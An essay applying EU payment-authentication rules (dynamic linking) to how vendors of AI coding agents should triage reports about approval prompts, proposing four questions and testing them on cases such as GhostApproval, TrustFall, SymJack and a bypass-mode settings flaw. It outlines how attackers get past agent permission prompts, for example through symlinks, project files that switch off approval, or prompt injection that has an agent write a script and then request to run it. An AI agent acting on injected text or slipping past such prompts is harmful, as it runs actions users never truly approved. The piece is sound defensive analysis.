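EU law regulates how banks ask customers to approve online payments, so banks can't decide for themselves what an approval covers. A bank normally has to check at least two kinds of proof, such as something the customer knows (a PIN), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). This check, called strong customer authentication, produces a code that the bank needs before it pays. For online payments, the code must also be tied to one particular payment, which is called dynamic linking.

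The chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, part of the EU's technical standards for payments, requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank must also protect the details on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process.

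Suppose the cookbook's owner pays a photographer €200. The bank's app shows the amount and the photographer's name, the owner confirms with a fingerprint, and the app produces a code for that payment. If an attacker then substitutes another account, the code no longer matches, so the bank refuses to pay rather than treating the fingerprint as approval of the altered payment.

The law lets banks choose how to achieve the result it requires. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the standards don't prescribe a technical solution. In another answer, it allowed a code calculated from only part of the payee's account number, or none of it, as long as all the conditions are still met.

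A bank must protect the details it shows to the payer. If it sends the amount or the payee by text message, the EBA expects it to secure that information, but the bank has no such duty when the message contains only a one-time password. In November, Anthropic reportedly took the opposite view of its own prompts, saying that the details displayed in them were not part of the security control.

If a customer denies having authorized a payment, EU law also requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault, as the EBA explains. A record that someone used the customer's card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed. A vendor relies on the same kind of record when it closes a report because its log contains an approval click.

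### What carries over to agents

This law doesn't apply to an agent that edits files, but its design would work well in any product that controls both the approval prompt and the action. A coding agent could tie an approval to a file's real location and its exact new contents, and refuse to write if either changed after the user approved the edit. OpenAI already does something similar for hooks in Codex. The design suits commands less well, because no two facts summarize a command the way the amount and the payee summarize a payment.

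Dynamic linking also lets a payer approve a batch of payments with one code, if the code is specific to the total amount and the named payees. An agent could likewise ask once before retitling forty recipes, if the approval prompt listed all forty.

The EU's planned payments regulation would add rules for standing permissions. An April text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps dynamic linking and lets banks make some recurring transfers without asking the payer to authenticate each one. The payer and payee must first agree how often the payments happen, how much they are and when the amount can vary, and the payer must authenticate when setting this up. This permission is much narrower than an allow rule that covers every command.

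It also matters who received the permission. Payments that a merchant triggers without the customer's involvement can skip authentication. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that a purchase the customer asked an AI agent to make doesn't qualify, because the customer triggered the payment and gave the instruction to the agent rather than the merchant. A standing mandate to the merchant itself could qualify. This is one payments specialist's reading of a text that isn't law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, and Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

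Card companies have noticed the same gap in their records. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way to share what a consumer authorized an agent to do.

Criminals increasingly get around dynamic linking by tricking people into authenticating payments themselves, and agent vendors should expect the same problem. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), such manipulation accounted for more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value. Customers bore about 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024. The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank found that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European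 Economic Area, where the law doesn't require such checks, though other differences between countries may explain some of that gap.

An accurate approval screen can't protect someone a swindler has persuaded to want the payment. Even then, the payer's consent doesn't settle who should bear the loss, and the law doesn't have to leave all of it with the payer. The Council of the EU text distinguishes unauthorized payments from fraudulent ones that the payer authorized. In some cases, a company that hosted the illegal content behind either kind of payment would have to compensate the payment provider.

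### Four questions for a triager

No vendor, regulator or standards body has adopted the test below. It is a synthesis of the payment rules, Anthropic's before-or-after rule and the argument that consent covers only what the prompt described. A triager would ask, in this order:

1. Did the approval come before the effect?
2. Did the user, or someone entitled to act for the user, give the approval or set the rule that gave it?
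3. Did the prompt state the real target and arguments, meaning the inputs passed to the command or tool?
4. Did the effect stay within what the prompt stated?

If any answer is no, the user's approval is not a valid reason to dismiss the report. The vendor may still close it for another reason, such as a duplicate report, trivial harm or a published exclusion.

If every answer is yes, the approval was informed and the triager can reject any claim that the user didn't consent. The report may still reveal a design weakness, such as a dialog with the risky answer already selected. The product team should hear about that weakness, but the vendor can treat the fix as an improvement to a defense-in-depth feature. A separate flaw, such as a sandbox that failed during an approved command, still needs its own assessment.

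Sometimes no prompt appears because a standing rule already allows the action. The triager then asks what the user saw when creating the rule, and whether the action stayed within it. A rule supplied by an attacker's project doesn't count as approval, because the user didn't set it. In an unattended run, an engineer's deliberate decision to let a project's programs start counts as approval, but a default that nobody chose does not.

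A product might also infer a rule from the user's habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about how they respond to agents' permission requests. They recommend against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. If an agent stops asking after twenty approvals in a row and the user never agreed to that, the rule came from the product, and the vendor can't attribute it to the user.

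The table applies the test to six cases:

| Case | First "no" | Does the approval justify dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf wrote to a file before its Accept button appeared | Approval before the effect | No |
| A project's settings file put Claude Code in bypass mode (CVE-2026-33068) | Rule set by someone entitled to set it | No |
| Claude Code's trust dialog didn't mention the tool servers it would start (TrustFall) | Real target and arguments stated | No |
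| Claude Code's edit prompt named a link instead of the file behind it (GhostApproval) | Real target and arguments stated | No |
| Cursor kept a tool server approved after someone changed what it ran | Effect within what was stated | No |
| A user approves a dangerous command that the prompt shows accurately | None | Yes |

The test leads to the same conclusion as the vendors on the bypass-mode flaw, which Anthropic fixed, and the tool-server flaw, which Cursor fixed. It leads to a different conclusion from Anthropic's on GhostApproval and TrustFall.

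TrustFall is the most debatable entry. Anthropic could argue that the dialog's mention of executing files was enough, but the dialog didn't say that a program would start as soon as the user pressed Enter. Under this test, a vendor can defend that wording, but it can't rely on the keypress alone.

The last row will sometimes give a harsh result. An attacker's text may have led the agent to propose the command, and a tired user may have lost a week's work by approving it. The attacker is to blame, and the vendor may have good reasons to add a sandbox or an undo feature, but the approval prompt did what the vendor could reasonably promise.

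### What a prompt can promise

One could object that no prompt can state everything a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and classed 31 as involving "uninformative approval", because the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. In one, the agent asked to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run. The paper concludes that users can't make informed approvals in such cases.

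That standard is too demanding for triage, since no prompt for a command could meet it. A vendor can promise to describe the action it is about to take, but not everything that follows from it:

| Prompt | What the vendor can promise to state | What it can't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | The file's real location and the new text | What other programs will do with the file |
| Run a command | The exact command, the folder it runs in, and the real location of any file it names directly | What the program does once it starts |
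| Call an MCP tool | The server, the tool and all the inputs | What the server does with them |
| Make a payment | The amount and the payee | Whether the payee is honest |
| Trust a folder | Which programs the project will start, and whether another prompt will follow | What those programs do |

Under this division, the setup script passes if the prompt showed the full command. SymJack fails because the prompt didn't show where the copy would go. This standard is therefore stricter than the MCP rule for one-click installation.

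The distinction between an action and its results leaves a gap. An agent under an attacker's influence could write a harmful script inside the project, where the user allows edits without a prompt, and then ask to run it. The prompt to run the script would be accurate, and the answers to all four questions could be yes. A vendor could narrow the gap by telling the user that the agent wrote the script in this session and that nobody has reviewed it. Better wording can't close the gap, because the user would still have to understand the script. Only an enforced limit, such as a sandbox, restricts what the script can do.

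Vendors might also exploit the division by writing vague descriptions. A dialog that asks permission to "set up the project" accurately describes almost any action, so the test requires the target and arguments as well as an accurate description.

### Will people read a more accurate prompt?

People already skip much of what approval prompts contain, and extra detail could make this worse. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

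The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample wasn't meant to represent all developers. The link with incidents is also hard to interpret, since people who approve carelessly may run into more of them. Still, the survey suggests that even developers who are generally careful sometimes approve carelessly.

However, the test requires accurate prompts, which needn't be longer. For example, a prompt can name the file a link leads to instead of the link, which changes a few words. If the full command is very long, the product can show the target first and let the user scroll through the rest, as long as it hides nothing and doesn't accept an approval before the user can see the whole command.

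Asking less often would help more than shortening each prompt, but the evidence on letting users write their own rules is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants set one rule for each category of consequence and then supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

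Salerno and colleagues suggest making consequential actions easier to review and showing whether the user can reverse them. They also want products to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These are sensible design goals, but a product that falls short of them doesn't necessarily have a vulnerability.

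### Where triage can stop

Vendors reasonably want a point at which they can stop investigating, and they would never reach one if every deceived user counted as evidence of a flaw. The four questions provide that point. If the approval was valid, the prompt was accurate and the effect stayed within what the user approved, the vendor has no further questions about consent to answer. A new prompt injection that produces an accurate prompt for a harmful command doesn't need its own vulnerability case, which is close to what Bargury recommended.

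With these questions, triagers also don't have to guess what a user was thinking. They can compare the time of the approval with the time of the effect, find out who set the rule, and check the prompt against what the agent did. A researcher who wants a quick decision can include these facts in the report.

Vendors would still receive more valid reports than they accept now. Researchers would look for approval prompts that cut off long arguments, display look-alike letters or miss a link in a path. Some of these faults would be trivial, and vendors can give those low severity scores and fix them in an ordinary release. Many faults will probably share a cause. Cursor, for example, fixed two separate findings by repairing how it tracked links.

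### What vendors would need to change

Wiz proposed three remedies after GhostApproval. Products should resolve links before displaying a prompt, so that the user sees the real target. They should explicitly warn the user when the target is outside the project, and make a write to a sensitive file look very different from a routine edit. They should never write to disk before the user authorizes it, because a confirmation dialog should prevent unwanted writes rather than offer to undo them.

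These remedies would fix most of the faults in that case. But if a product resolves the link, shows the result and then follows the link again when it writes, an attacker may be able to change the destination in between. Dynamic linking addresses this by invalidating the approval if anything changes. An agent would need to check the target again as part of the write, or keep the file it originally checked open, and ask the user again if anything differed.

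The warning about files outside the project should also show the real destination, which GitHub's Copilot CLI left out in the SymJack tests. Prompts should be accurate for files inside the project too, since SymJack could do its damage by changing the agent's settings there.

Undo is still useful for edits the user has allowed in advance, but it can't replace approval where the product has told the user it will ask first. It also can't recover a password that has already left the computer.

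### What vendors should publish

Researchers often learn a vendor's position on approval only when the vendor closes their report. A vendor could avoid this by publishing a threat model that states which prompts it defends, against which attackers, and why it excludes the rest. For example, it could promise to show the correct file in every edit prompt, even if a stranger wrote the project, but exclude attackers who already control the user's account, because they could alter the agent itself.

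Microsoft does part of this for Windows. Besides its boundaries, it lists and explains components that people commonly mistake for them. For instance, it warns customers not to rely on Windows Server Containers to separate hostile tenants and directs them to a stronger kind of container. It also dates its revisions, so a researcher can see whether a rule changed before or after a report. An agent vendor that doesn't intend to defend its folder trust dialog could list it in the same way.

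Some open-source projects explain their exclusions even more fully. The policy of curl, a data-transfer tool, lists sixteen categories of problem that don't count as security issues and gives a reason for each. For example, it excludes attacks that depend on tricking the user into running a crafted curl command, because an attacker who can do that could get the user to run something far worse without curl.

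That exclusion resembles the argument that an approved action isn't a vulnerability, and it is right for curl because the user enters the command and curl doesn't describe it to them first. An agent vendor could apply the same exclusion when users paste a stranger's command into a terminal. The vendor couldn't fairly apply it to an approval prompt that its own product wrote incorrectly, since the attack then depends on that product's mistake. Because the curl project gives the reason for its exclusion, anyone can work out which cases the exclusion covers.

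The threat model for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, classes data arriving over the network as untrusted, and the operating system and the developer's own code as trusted. Agent vendors need to be equally clear about project files, which may come from the user, a colleague or a stranger. The developers of Django, a toolkit for building websites, also give worked examples of reports they would consider invalid. Researchers would learn more from a few sample approval prompts, each with the vendor's ruling, than from a general statement that users are responsible for what they approve.

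A written policy can also reduce the number of weak reports. Some AI tools that search code for vulnerabilities read a project's policy files first. One found a way to crash curl with a malicious configuration file, but classified the crash as an ordinary bug because the policy excluded attacks that need the user to run curl with an attacker's settings.

A vendor that excludes reports of software not behaving as documented should word the exclusion carefully. Most such mismatches are ordinary bugs, but a mismatch becomes a security problem when someone relied on the description for protection, such as when a function is documented as making web input safe but doesn't. Users rely on an approval prompt in the same way, because they have to use its description to decide whether to let the agent act.
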